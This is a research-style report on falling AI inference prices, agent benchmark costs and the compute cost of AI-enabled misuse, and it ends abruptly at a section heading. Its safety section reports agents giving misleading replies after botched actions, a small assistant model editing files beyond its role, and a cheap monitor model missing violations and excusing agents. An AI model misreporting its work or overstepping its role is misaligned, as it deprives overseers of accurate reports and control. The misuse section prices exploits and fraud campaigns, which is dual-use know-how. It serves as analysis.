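Weighting probably explains part of the difference between the two hedonic results. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to models that customers use more, whereas Zhu counts each listing about equally. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, weighting by use raised Zhu's estimate of the annual price fall from 86% to 95%. Zhang and colleagues also adjust for speed and for how much text a model can take in at once, and their data start almost a year earlier.

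| Measure | Source | Period | Fall per year | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a score, counting tokens used | Roodman and Bye | Since 2023 | 92% | 13 |
| Cheapest way to reach a score, counting tokens used | Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | 80–90% | 5–10 |
| Hedonic index per token, weighted by use | Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 to October 2026 | 71% | 3.4 |
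| Cheapest model above a fixed ability, per token | Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | 37–57% | 1.6–2.3 |
| Hedonic index per token, unweighted | Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | 1.7 |
| Matched-model index, unweighted | Zhang and colleagues | February 2024 to October 2026 | 14% | 1.2 |
| Matched-model index, unweighted | Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% | 1.1 |

The fourth row is evidence that differences in method don't fully explain the differences between the estimates. Zhu also used a threshold method, tracking the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, but found a decline far smaller than 13-fold. The price fell 37% a year for the median ability of January 2025 and 57% a year for the 75th percentile, though the second figure is very sensitive to errors in measuring ability.

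Several differences probably contribute. Zhu used the price of a token, so savings from shorter answers do not count. Many models had already reached both levels by January 2025, and prices fall more slowly once that has happened. The ability scale combines 64 benchmarks, so a cheap model can't qualify by doing well on just one. The 13-fold rate is best read as the rate for particular kinds of question, measured from when a model first answers them well.

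### Contaminated benchmarks

A model that has seen a benchmark's questions during training can score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Newer models have had more chances to see old questions, so this contamination could make cheap new models look better than they are. The price of a given level of ability would then appear to fall faster than it really does.

Zhu checked the ten benchmarks that connect older and newer models on the ability scale. Nine had enough data to test whether they work differently for models released in different years, and six did. Contamination would produce that pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways. Dropping the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998), but it slowed the estimated fall in hedonic prices from 40% to 29% a year, and the interval around the 29% estimate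 includes zero. Under two other ways of handling measurement error, the fall slowed from 53% to 30% and from 59% to 32%.

A hedonic index can change this much while the ranking stays the same because it depends on how much better one model is than another. Suppose contamination had inflated the scores of C and D in the invented market by ten points each. With the true scores, the hedonic fall would be 39% instead of 50%. The threshold result would change more, because C would no longer reach 70 points. The cheapest model that did would still cost $10, so the tenfold fall would disappear. The threshold method depends heavily on whichever cheap model first reaches the threshold, so one inflated score can greatly distort the result.

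Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy but think their numbers are reasonably representative. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 5.3-fold a year when they counted only the models that were the best value for money, and 3.8-fold when they counted every model. They suggest that developers of the models that weren't the best value were often aiming for something else, such as speed, so the lower figure need not mean slower progress.

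### Discounts and prices below cost

Zhu's main index uses list prices, which can differ from what people pay. It averages input and output token prices, weighted three to one, and leaves out caching, bulk discounts and private contracts. If those discounts grew during the period, the prices buyers paid fell faster than the index.

An index built this way omits caching, which is a serious omission for agents. It would not have changed when Anthropic cut Fable's cached rate in September, even though the cut made the agent step costed earlier about a quarter cheaper.

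OpenRouter's pay-as-you-go customers pay list prices. Zhang and colleagues find that the average price these customers paid per token fell only 17% a year, while the price of a given level of ability fell 71%. Customers as a group evidently used much of the improvement to get better models instead of lower prices. This is the performance effect, and it makes the average price paid a poor guide to what the cheapest adequate agent costs.

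Some of the fall in prices may come from companies selling at a loss. Nils Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, expected the curve to be much flatter if it included AI companies' losses. Open-weight models provide a partial check because anyone with the hardware can serve them, so a host can't easily charge a large markup and has less to gain from selling at a loss to build market share. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of reaching a given score with open-weight models still fell about 4.6-fold a year in both science and mathematics. Losses at the large companies are therefore unlikely to explain most of the decline.

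While a subsidy lasts, people can run agents at the subsidised price even if the provider makes no profit. If the price of an open-weight model later rises, the cost of renting a suitable machine limits the increase, because users can run the model themselves.

### From tokens to finished tasks

A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight leading reasoning models on 12 kinds of task, including agent tasks. In 32% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more across all the tasks, which implies that it used roughly seven times as many tokens. Some models took ten times as many turns as others on the same request. The same model could also use 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens on one run of a request as on another,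 so deployers can only roughly estimate their bill from list prices.

Zhu tried to build a hedonic index per completed task by multiplying each model's price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The result is closer to the cost per attempt, because it does not divide by the share of attempts that succeed. One version of the index rose 36% a year, another more than doubled, and a third fell 38%. The interval around each estimate included both a rise and a fall. Zhu concludes that the data do not establish a decline, and withdrew a per-task result reported in the paper's first version.

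This is a weak test, however, because the token counts were measured only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. If a model became less wordy over its life, the data would not show the saving. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so Zhu says they cannot be used to test its 13-fold estimate either. That study measured costs directly, which makes it the better evidence for exam questions, but neither source is enough to determine how fast the cost of a finished job is falling for longer work by agents.

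### Why prices fell

Gundlach and colleagues separate three causes: better algorithms, cheaper hardware and stronger competition. They start with open-weight models, on the assumption that competition already keeps those prices close to the cost of serving them. The cost of a given score on these models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond. Hardware accounts for about 1.43-fold of that, since the cost of a given amount of computing performance falls about 30% a year. Dividing one by the other leaves 3.2-fold for algorithms. The fall across all models was slightly larger than for open-weight ones, and the difference gives a rough figure for competition:

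GPQA Diamond: 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3

Competition mathematics: 3.3 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 2.5 (competition) ≈ 11.7

The contribution of algorithms is nearly the same for both subjects, but the figure for competition varies widely. The intervals around the two underlying rates overlap so much that the effect of competition on either benchmark could be close to zero.

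"Algorithms" here covers every non-hardware change that reduces the cost of getting the same result. One example is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Another is the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, so each token takes about an eighteenth of the computation that using all of them would.

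*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes nearly all of the fall in prices to software and design, and none to hardware. This is weaker evidence, because the paper's price history contains only 62 observations and its method attributes to technology any price change that the measured inputs can't explain, which would include cuts in profit margins. One of the paper's examples suggests that those cuts were large. DeepSeek launched its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI was charging $15 for o1.

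How long prices can keep falling depends on why they are falling. A company can give up its profit margin only once, whereas developers can keep finding ways to do the same work with less computation. Efficiency gains built into an open-weight model also stay available to anyone who has downloaded it, whatever happens to hosted prices.

### The rate that matters to a new deployer

Each measure fits a different buyer. The matched-model index is close to what a deployer who never switches models pays, at least until the developer withdraws the model, which Zhang and colleagues find happens after about sixteen months. A hedonic index weighted by use better describes the prices facing a company that buys many models for many purposes. Someone who needs an agent just good enough for one job wants the cheapest model that can do it. The threshold method tracks the price of that model, so it is the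 right measure for the access effect.

Using the wrong price statistic can greatly change the answer. Suppose a job costs $1,000 in inference when an agent can first do it. If the price then follows Roodman and Bye's pattern, with the quarterly fall slowing steadily from 66% to 32% over two years, the job costs around $30 after one year and less than $5 after two. At Zhu's hedonic rate, it would still cost about $360 after two years, which an individual would hesitate to pay.

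With the $500 of set-up assumed in the earlier illustration, the totals after two years are about $505 and $860. The choice of index therefore changes the cost of starting by less than a factor of two, but the cost of each further run by a factor of more than seventy.

The threshold an agent has to reach is harder to identify. A model that answers 75% of exam questions correctly may be useful to a student, but an agent that gets each step right 75% of the time would almost never finish a 50-step job. Agents therefore often need a much higher level of ability than the scores in these studies represent, and models may have reached that level only recently or not at all. If they reached it only recently, the price of the job may soon fall at the fastest rates in the data. To find out, researchers need trials that record both the cost of running an agent and how often it finishes the job.

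## Benchmark trials: what cheap models can do as agents

In trials that measured success, cost and time together, cheap models could finish many short office jobs for a few cents. Small models working alone usually fail at long programming jobs, but they can do much of the work if a larger model supervises them. These trials test whether low token prices make finished jobs cheap. They cannot show who runs agents, because the researchers chose the tasks, set up the software and paid the bills.

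The idea that small models could do most of an agent's work predates most of this evidence. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) objected to the usual practice of sending every agent request to one large general-purpose model. They argued that small models suit most requests, which tend to be narrow and repetitive. They also put the cost of serving a model with 7 billion parameters at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost for one with 70 to 175 billion.

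### Short office tasks

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, gave 14 models 161 office tasks, from simple scheduling to jobs that involved coordinating several systems. Each model attempted every task three times. An attempt passed if it scored at least 0.75 for completing the task and recovering from errors, and any forbidden action reduced the score to zero. The researchers checked the services' own logs and the files left behind, so an agent could not pass just by reporting success. Their results for five of the models were:

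| Model | Cost of one attempt | Time | Tasks solved in all three attempts | Cost per task solved in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | 189 s | 71% | $2.67 |
| GPT 5.4 | $0.54 | 137 s | 60% | $2.69 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | $0.11 | 53 s | 57% | $0.58 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.07 | 204 s | 42% | $0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.05 | 67 s | 48% | $0.31 |

The last column divides the cost of all three attempts by the number of tasks a model solved every time. A deployer who ran each task once would pay less per success: 7 to 10 cents with Gemini 3 Flash and 78 to 89 cents with Opus 4.6. These are ranges because the success rate of a single attempt must lie between the share of tasks solved every time and the share solved at least once. On either measure, Gemini 3 Flash costs roughly a ninth as much as Opus 4.6. But not every cheap model is competent. Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight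 model, solved only 7% of the tasks in all three attempts.

The gap in performance between cheap and expensive models is smaller among newer ones. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in areas such as customer support, payments and travel, with a language model playing the customer. An agent passed only if it met every condition set for the task, which could include taking the right actions in the right order, leaving the final records correct and making no forbidden changes. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 448 tasks for $4.77 in total, or about one cent per passed task. Claude Opus 5 passed 459 for $191, or 42 cents each. The best system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 464 for $16.12. These costs assume that all input is billed at the full rate, so a deployer who used caching would pay less.

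Muse Glimmer 30B, an open-weight model at the upper end of the small range, passed 437 tasks. Belcak and colleagues' claim holds up well on this kind of work, but how well depends on the model. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B is the same size and passed only 357.

### What a failure costs

An agent's bill is only part of the cost if someone has to put its mistakes right:

Expected cost per task = cost of one attempt + failure rate × cost of a failure

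A more expensive model is worth buying when a failure costs more than the difference in price divided by the difference in success rate. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) values a user's time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. Applying that wage to Banerjee and colleagues' results gives the repair time at which each upgrade starts to pay:

| Upgrade | Break-even cost of a failure | Repair time at $33.54 an hour |
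|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano to GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.03 | 3 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.71 | 76 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Claude Opus 5 | $16.93 | 30 minutes |

GPT-4.1 Nano was the cheapest of the priced systems, but it failed 91 more tasks than Luna and cost only $2.63 less, a saving that is not worth the extra failures for almost any job. The break-even figure for Opus 5 is very rough because it depends on a difference of 11 tasks, and 30 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's results changed between two runs of the same test.

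Retrying also helps less than the formula for cost per completed task implies. Gemini 3 Flash solved 67% of Ye and colleagues' office tasks at least once in three attempts, and 48% in all three. If every attempt at every task had the same chance of success, the 48% figure would put that chance at about 79%, and the model would have solved 99% of the tasks at least once.

### Why long tasks are harder

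The earlier 50-step example, in which one wrong step ruins the job, extends to longer jobs. An agent that gets each step right with probability p finishes a job of n steps with probability p^n. Suppose that Luna gets 99% of steps right and Fable 5.2 gets 99.9%. At the prices worked out earlier, $0.00054 and $0.032 a step, the costs are:

| Steps in the job | Luna finishes | Luna, cost per completed job | Fable finishes | Fable, cost per completed job |
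|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | $0.04 | 95% | $1.68 |
| 200 | 13% | $0.81 | 82% | $7.82 |
| 500 | 0.7% | $41 | 61% | $26 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | $12,500 | 37% | $87 |

With these assumed error rates, Luna becomes the more expensive agent at about 450 steps, even though each of its steps costs a sixtieth as much.

Real agents are less fragile, because they can notice a mistake and undo it. Checking the work along the way also greatly reduces the cost. If Luna did the 1,000-step job in 20 blocks of 50 steps, with a free and reliable test after each block, it would have to repeat only the blocks that failed, and the job would cost about 89 cents. Cheap agents are therefore most useful on long jobs that a deployer can break up and test automatically.

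Trials confirm that small models fall further behind as tasks get longer. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) tested 36 open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs with estimates of how long each would take an experienced engineer. They compared two models from the same family in detail, GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) and GLM-4.7 (355 billion). The smaller model solved 62% of repairs estimated to take under 15 minutes, and the larger solved 77%. The rates were 36% and 68% for repairs of up to an hour, and 2% and 36% for longer ones. The longest group had only 45 repairs, so the smaller model's 2% is a single success.

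Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but so would tasks that contain one step the small model can never do. Splitting up the job helps a deployer only if errors are compounding.

### Small models working with a large one

Deployers can also combine models. Zhou and colleagues used their recorded runs to simulate a cascade, in which the small model tries each task first and the large model starts from scratch if the small one fails or runs out of time. If the small model's attempt costs s, the large model's costs L and the small model succeeds with probability q, the expected cost is s + (1 − q)L. The cascade saves money only when s/L is less than q. On the longest repairs, the small model's attempts would have to cost less than 2% of the large model's.

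Across all the repairs with complete records, the cascade reduced computing time by 16%, from 2,585 to 2,160 GPU-hours. On easy repairs, it saved 33.5%. The success rate did not fall. A router that knew each task's difficulty in advance would have saved only slightly more overall, 18%. But the simulation used the benchmark's own tests to detect failures. Someone fixing a new bug may have no such tests, and would have to accept some bad repairs or use the large model to check them.

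Gu and Lin (2026), in *Delegent*, kept the large model in charge throughout. GPT-6.1 Sol planned the work, wrote most of the code and decided what to accept, while a small model searched the code, read files, ran tests and returned short reports. On 50 long programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, Sol alone solved 29 at $2.11 per attempt, or $3.64 per solved task. With Qwen3.8-27B as its assistant, it also solved 29, at $0.81 per attempt including the small model's cost, or $1.39 per solved task.

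The small models could not have done these jobs alone. On 30 of the DeepSWE tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved five by itself and MiniCPM5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that fits on a laptop, solved none. But MiniCPM did about as well as Qwen as an assistant, and Sol solved 30 tasks with its help. MiniCPM needed about 106 calls per task, compared with 82 for Qwen. Sol made fewer than 50 with either assistant.

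Delegation saves less on short tasks. When Sol alone would have made fewer than 25 calls, delegating reduced the cost only to about 60% of what Sol would have cost alone, and on 11% of these tasks it raised the cost. The savings also depend on how the large model works. Claude Opus 5.5 plans before it acts and does less searching and testing, so delegating reduced its cost only to 69%.

Much of the benefit came from telling Sol what to hand over. Without that instruction, Sol solved only 22 tasks with MiniCPM5-2B, seven fewer than it solved alone. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) similarly improved small models by changing the software around them. Its framework shortens prompts and splits complex requests into parts, which raised average success by 13.2% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.0% for one with 32 billion. Someone with a weak model and good software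 may therefore be able to do more than you would expect from the model's own scores.

These results support a narrower claim than Belcak and colleagues made. Small models can make most of an agent's calls, but on long jobs a deployer still needs a large one to plan the work and judge the results. If the large model is hosted, its provider can still refuse the job. But the provider sees less of the work, because the small model's searches and test results stay on the deployer's machine and only its reports reach the large model.

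### Speed and effort

Cheap agents are often fast, but not always. In Ye and colleagues' trials, GLM 5 Turbo made a tool call about every 4 seconds, Gemini 3 Flash every 7 and Claude Opus 4.6 every 13 or 14. DeepSeek V3.2 was as slow as Opus at a ninth of the price. Size is also a poor guide to speed. Among the systems that Banerjee and colleagues tested, the fastest and slowest both had 30 billion parameters, with average model latencies of 5.9 and 85 seconds. Latency also depends on the hardware and how busy it is, so these figures reflect the whole set-up, not just the model.

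GLM 5 Turbo finished an average office task, with 13 tool calls, in 53 seconds, so a person would have had less than a minute to stop it partway through.

Combining models usually makes tasks take longer. The cascade that saved 16% of GPU-hours doubled the average time per repair, from 42 to 85 minutes. In Gu and Lin's trials, delegating to Qwen3.8-27B raised the median time for a DeepSWE task from 25 to 38 minutes. At $33.54 an hour, having a person wait the extra 13 minutes costs about $7.30, while delegation saved $1.30. Delegation therefore saves money overall only if nobody is waiting for the result, as when an agent works overnight.

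*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* measured how much higher effort settings cost on DeepSWE tasks that a model solved at every setting, where extra effort could not have improved the outcome. GPT-5.6 Luna's cost rose 13.6-fold, although this estimate rests on only four tasks. Input accounted for 69 to 91% of the bills and reasoning for at most 15%, so agents at higher effort settings apparently spend the money mainly on reading.

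A higher effort setting can be worth the extra cost, depending on the model. In Ye and colleagues' trials, the highest setting raised the share of office tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every time from 32% to 56%, but GPT 5.4's share rose only from 58% to 60%. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) therefore treats each combination of model and setting as a separate product. A trial that tests each model at only one setting can easily rank a cheap agent too high or too low.

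### The dispute over long tasks

METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, measures an agent's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have grown very quickly, and researchers disagree about whether the best agents are also becoming more expensive per hour of human work they replace.

Ord studied a METR chart showing how far each model's horizon extends as the budget for each task rises. At their most economical points, OpenAI's o3 cost $40 for work that takes a human an hour, and Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.40. Near the limit of their abilities, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour, GPT-5 cost $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour. A software engineer costs $120 an hour. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord calls "moderate evidence"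 that these costs are rising. He warns that the OpenAI figures use prices estimated from an older model and may be several times too high.

In METR's data on individual runs, however, successful runs on tasks near each model's horizon cost about 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend from one leading model to the next. With spending on each task capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons still double about every three months, almost as fast as without the cap.

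Ord's figures are higher because he divides the budget cap needed to reach a given horizon by the length of that horizon. To reach a two-hour horizon, a model must also succeed on some much longer tasks, so the cap has to cover those too. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range requires a cap of over $10.

The individual runs are better evidence of what a typical job costs, and they include more recent models. But counting only successful runs understates the cost of using agents. Half the attempts at a model's horizon fail, so if failures cost as much as successes, each success costs about 6% of what a person would. Agents may also succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for their length. Neither correction seems large enough to bring an agent's cost close to a person's.

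Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that agents' inference bills may rise because the agents are doing larger tasks, even if the cost relative to human labour stays the same.

Epoch AI instead looks at how the cost of the same task changes over time, and estimates that it falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, reaching 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with a model available in April 2025 and 5 million with one available that December. The cost fell about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch AI notes that Ord compared only the best models available at the time of their release, so his data could not have shown this fall.

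Most of these claims are compatible. Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour and the best agent costs 3% of that, so a one-hour task costs $3.60. If the longest task the agent can do starts at one hour and doubles every three months, the best agent can do a 16-hour task a year later. At the same 3% of the engineer's cost, that task costs $58, or 16 times as much as the hardest task the year before. If the cost of a fixed ability also falls by 80% each year, the original one-hour task then costs 72 cents.

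The remaining disagreement is about whether the 3% is rising, and METR's individual runs are the best evidence that it isn't. The falling price of a fixed task matters more to someone who can't yet afford an agent. Epoch AI cautions that this price may start to fall more slowly, because models below some minimum size may never be capable general-purpose agents.

### The lag of open-weight models

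People who want to run an agent without a provider's permission have to wait for an open-weight model that can do the job. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to measure that wait. It puts the lag at 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it tracks, and at almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. Epoch AI uses its own index of ability and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

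The lag looks longer on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Training on the public questions could explain the difference, though private benchmarks may also test different skills. For an unusual job, the lag is probably closer to 8 to 10 months.

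These estimates follow the best open-weight models, which are generally too large for a home computer. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter, takes up about 15 gigabytes and can fit on a high-end graphics card. The lag for models of this size seems to depend heavily on the work, so a single figure in months would be misleading. On Banerjee and colleagues' customer-service tasks, Muse Glimmer 30B scored within half a percentage point of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a leading closed model from earlier in 2026, which suggests a lag of less than a year. On DeepSWE's long programming tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 58%, though the samples differed in size.

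### Whether cheap agents are less safe

There is little direct evidence about compressed agents. Measuring how compression affects safety requires comparing a model with a compressed copy of itself, which neither office benchmark does. Epoch AI says heavily distilled models seem more brittle, but offers this as an impression.

The benchmarks also test whether agents follow rules. In Banerjee and colleagues' trials, 165 tasks prohibited certain actions or protected certain records. Agents respected these limits 91% of the time but completed the task correctly only 67% of the time, so most failures involved unfinished or mistaken work. A weak agent can look safer than it is on such a test, because it may never get far enough to attempt a forbidden action, or the software may not give it the necessary tool.

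False reassurance may be a bigger problem for an overseer. In one trial, an agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice, but its reply to the customer looked correct. Many tasks set conditions for what the agent told the customer, and every system sometimes met those conditions but failed the task. This happened in 18% of satisfactory replies from GPT-4.1 Nano, 11% from GPT-5.6 Luna, 10% from Claude Opus 5 and 8% from Muse Glimmer 30B, the lowest rate. The weakest models misled people more often, but small size alone did not make a model misleading.

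Ye and colleagues found that agents at every price level acted too readily on unclear instructions. One task asked the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list contained three people with that surname. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three attempts because they wrote to one of these people without asking which was meant. The researchers also made services fail at random. Opus 4.6 handled these failures best, but the cheap GLM 5 Turbo lost about half as much reliability as the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro.

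Small assistants can also exceed their role. Gu and Lin told the large model to make code changes itself, but the assistant MiniCPM5-2B edited source files in 9 of 50 runs. Qwen3.8-27B wrote almost nothing except temporary test scripts.

Using a cheap model to check an agent's work has limits too. When Ye and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the full record of each conversation and the grading rules, it missed 12 of 27 safety violations. Human reviewers confirmed all 12. Adding the services' logs did not help, and the model's assessments sometimes excused the agent's actions. Simple programmed rules, which compared each action with a list of forbidden ones, caught all 12 missed violations.

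## Simulations and experiments that put a price on misuse

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the inference for a single act of misuse cost from a fraction of a cent, for a phishing email, to about $1,000, for a working attack on a web browser. Whether cheaper inference brings in new attackers depends on their other costs. In one estimate of the cost of political persuasion, inference made up just over 1% of the total, so further price cuts would hardly matter. In a search for flaws in financial software, inference was the only cost the researchers counted.

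These cost figures test the claim that more people can run agents for harmful purposes. Researchers played the attacker in every case, so the figures show what an attacker could afford but not how many people have tried such attacks.

### Past campaigns rerun on small models

The broadest estimate comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) calculates how much computation several kinds of fraud and disinformation would need if small AI models produced all the material.

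Puri first measured how quickly the models that reach a given score are shrinking, using a public leaderboard that averages each model's results on six benchmarks and covers more than 5,000 open-weight models. For each date, Puri took all the models above a given score and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

Historical cases set the scale of the simulated campaigns. One was a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 divisive tweets on the Brexit referendum in two weeks. Another was a 2015 email fraud that cost the networking company Ubiquiti over $46 million. The remaining two were sexual extortion with about 100,000 fake images and telephone fraud with a cloned voice. Puri measured the computation needed to generate one post, image or stretch of speech, then worked out how fast a machine would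 have to be:

Required speed = computation for everything generated ÷ time available

The same formula, with memory traffic in place of computation, gives the memory speed the machine needs.

Nobody knows how long each message would be or how large a model would be needed, so Puri ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from set ranges to find out how much the answer varies. For the Brexit case, the ranges were 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, over 15 to 30 days, with a model of 2 to 30 billion parameters. Within each trial, every post had the same length and came from the same size of model, so high and low values could not cancel out. Puri took the middle 95% of the results and widened that range tenfold in each direction, to allow for extra work such as reasoning or background research at the upper limit and more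 efficient software at the lower.

For every campaign, most of the resulting range was within the capacity of a single Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip, or a single M2 Ultra, which Apple sells in desktop computers. Ten V100s would cover even the upper limits, and Puri puts their second-hand price at a few thousand dollars.

A rough check supports this. The largest version of the Brexit campaign, before the tenfold widening, is 10 million tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters performs about 60 billion operations per token, so writing all the posts in 15 days would take about 3% of a V100's processing power. Memory bandwidth is the tighter limit, because writing one post at a time would use about half of what the chip has. Buying the same tokens at DeepSeek V4 Flash's launch prices, with a 150-token prompt for each post, would cost an attacker about $5.

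At that price, the cost of computation wouldn't stop anyone from running such a campaign, and further price cuts would save the attacker at most $5. Puri's calculation leaves out the other costs. The simulated email fraud, for example, starts with the attacker already controlling the necessary company accounts, and the Brexit campaign needs 13,000 accounts on a social network. In the earlier illustration, set-up costs like these limited how many new actors a price cut could bring in.

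### Ordinary work needs as much computation

Puri also estimated the computation behind five ordinary business and research jobs, and reports that each needs more than any of the harmful campaigns. The larger jobs fit this claim better than the smaller ones. In units of a trillion operations, the estimates are:

| Job | Computation |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10–100 |
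| Screening a day's email for phishing at a 1,000-person company | 100–1,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of autonomous driving | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Training a recommendation system once | 1–10 million |

By the same rough check, the Brexit campaign would take between 10,000 and 600,000 of these units, more than either the call centre or the email filter. The filter's figure seems too low, because Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails and 100 tokens and gets 800,000 tokens instead of 10 million. Correcting this would raise the estimate to about 10,000 units, the same as the smallest version of the campaign.

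The finding that harmful and ordinary workloads overlap still holds. It is enough to support Puri's main conclusion, because a limit on computation low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate work, which matters for legal thresholds. Puri accepts that such limits could still restrain threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance or drone swarms.

The simulation's main weakness is that Puri assumes models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to run the campaigns. Some of the evidence for this is direct, including an experiment in which models with 7 billion parameters wrote political messages as persuasive as those written by people. For phishing, however, Puri relies on results for Claude 3.5 and infers that smaller open-weight models could do as well because they have overtaken Claude 3.5 in a chatbot ranking.

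The benchmark data are also old. The best model on the leaderboard scored only 52%, and the two language models Puri profiled, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B, date from 2023. The tenfold annual shrinkage is therefore a poor guide to the current rate. The assumption about ability is probably more realistic now, because small models have improved so much since then. An August 2025 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year or less. Even so, a high benchmark score doesn't show that a small model could sustain a fraud for two weeks.

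### Attacks that consist mostly of inference

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, so researchers can compare the cost of an attack with the amount it would steal. In a project for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran agents in October 2025 against 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws, using simulated copies of the blockchain so that no real money was at risk. One pass with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The agent found two exploitable flaws worth $3,694 in total, which would have left a profit of $218.

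Searching in this way pays when:

c < q × R

The cost of checking one contract is c, the share of contracts with a flaw the agent can exploit is q, and the average amount it takes from each of those is R. In the experiment, q was 0.07% and R was $1,847, so the agent could expect to take $1.30 per contract checked, barely more than the $1.22 cost of checking it. The agent found two flaws, one of which was worth about $2,500. If it had found only that one, it would have lost nearly $1,000.

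If inference were ten times cheaper, the same search would make over $3,300. It would also break even on flaws worth only $174 each, so attackers could profit from much poorer targets. Better models have a similar effect. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%.

An attacker can also save money by choosing a cheaper model. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tested agents on 541 smart-contract cases based on real attacks. DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% on exploitation at $0.37 per case, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 20.2% at $14.92. But every contract in the benchmark was known to be vulnerable, so these figures exclude the cost of searching through sound contracts, which made up most of the cost in Xiao and colleagues' experiment.

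The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the cheapest of these, but it made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was itself behind the best models of its time. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so a successful attack on a well-defended company could cost much more.

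Practising an attack against an automated opponent is also cheap. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), teams of agents competed against each other in security contests, and the published examples each lasted about 15 minutes or less. The whole series cost $194, averaging $4.88 per contest for one team and $3.57 for the other.

The best evidence on set-up costs comes from an Epoch AI experiment. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, could attack Firefox users in the days between the publication of a security fix and its delivery. The agent had up to 48 hours per attempt and succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each.

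That figure is the cost once everything was in place. Including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, the researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox, or about $17,000 for each of the six successes. They spent around another $100,000 on Google Chrome without success, but they don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger models.

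The $100,000 went on model use, so unlike the fixed $500 in the earlier illustration, it would fall along with the price of inference. Someone who obtained the finished set-up from another attacker could avoid most of that expense and pay only the $1,000. The $100,000 doesn't include the researchers' time, and an attacker without their skills might have spent more or given up.

### The open-weight lag in cybersecurity

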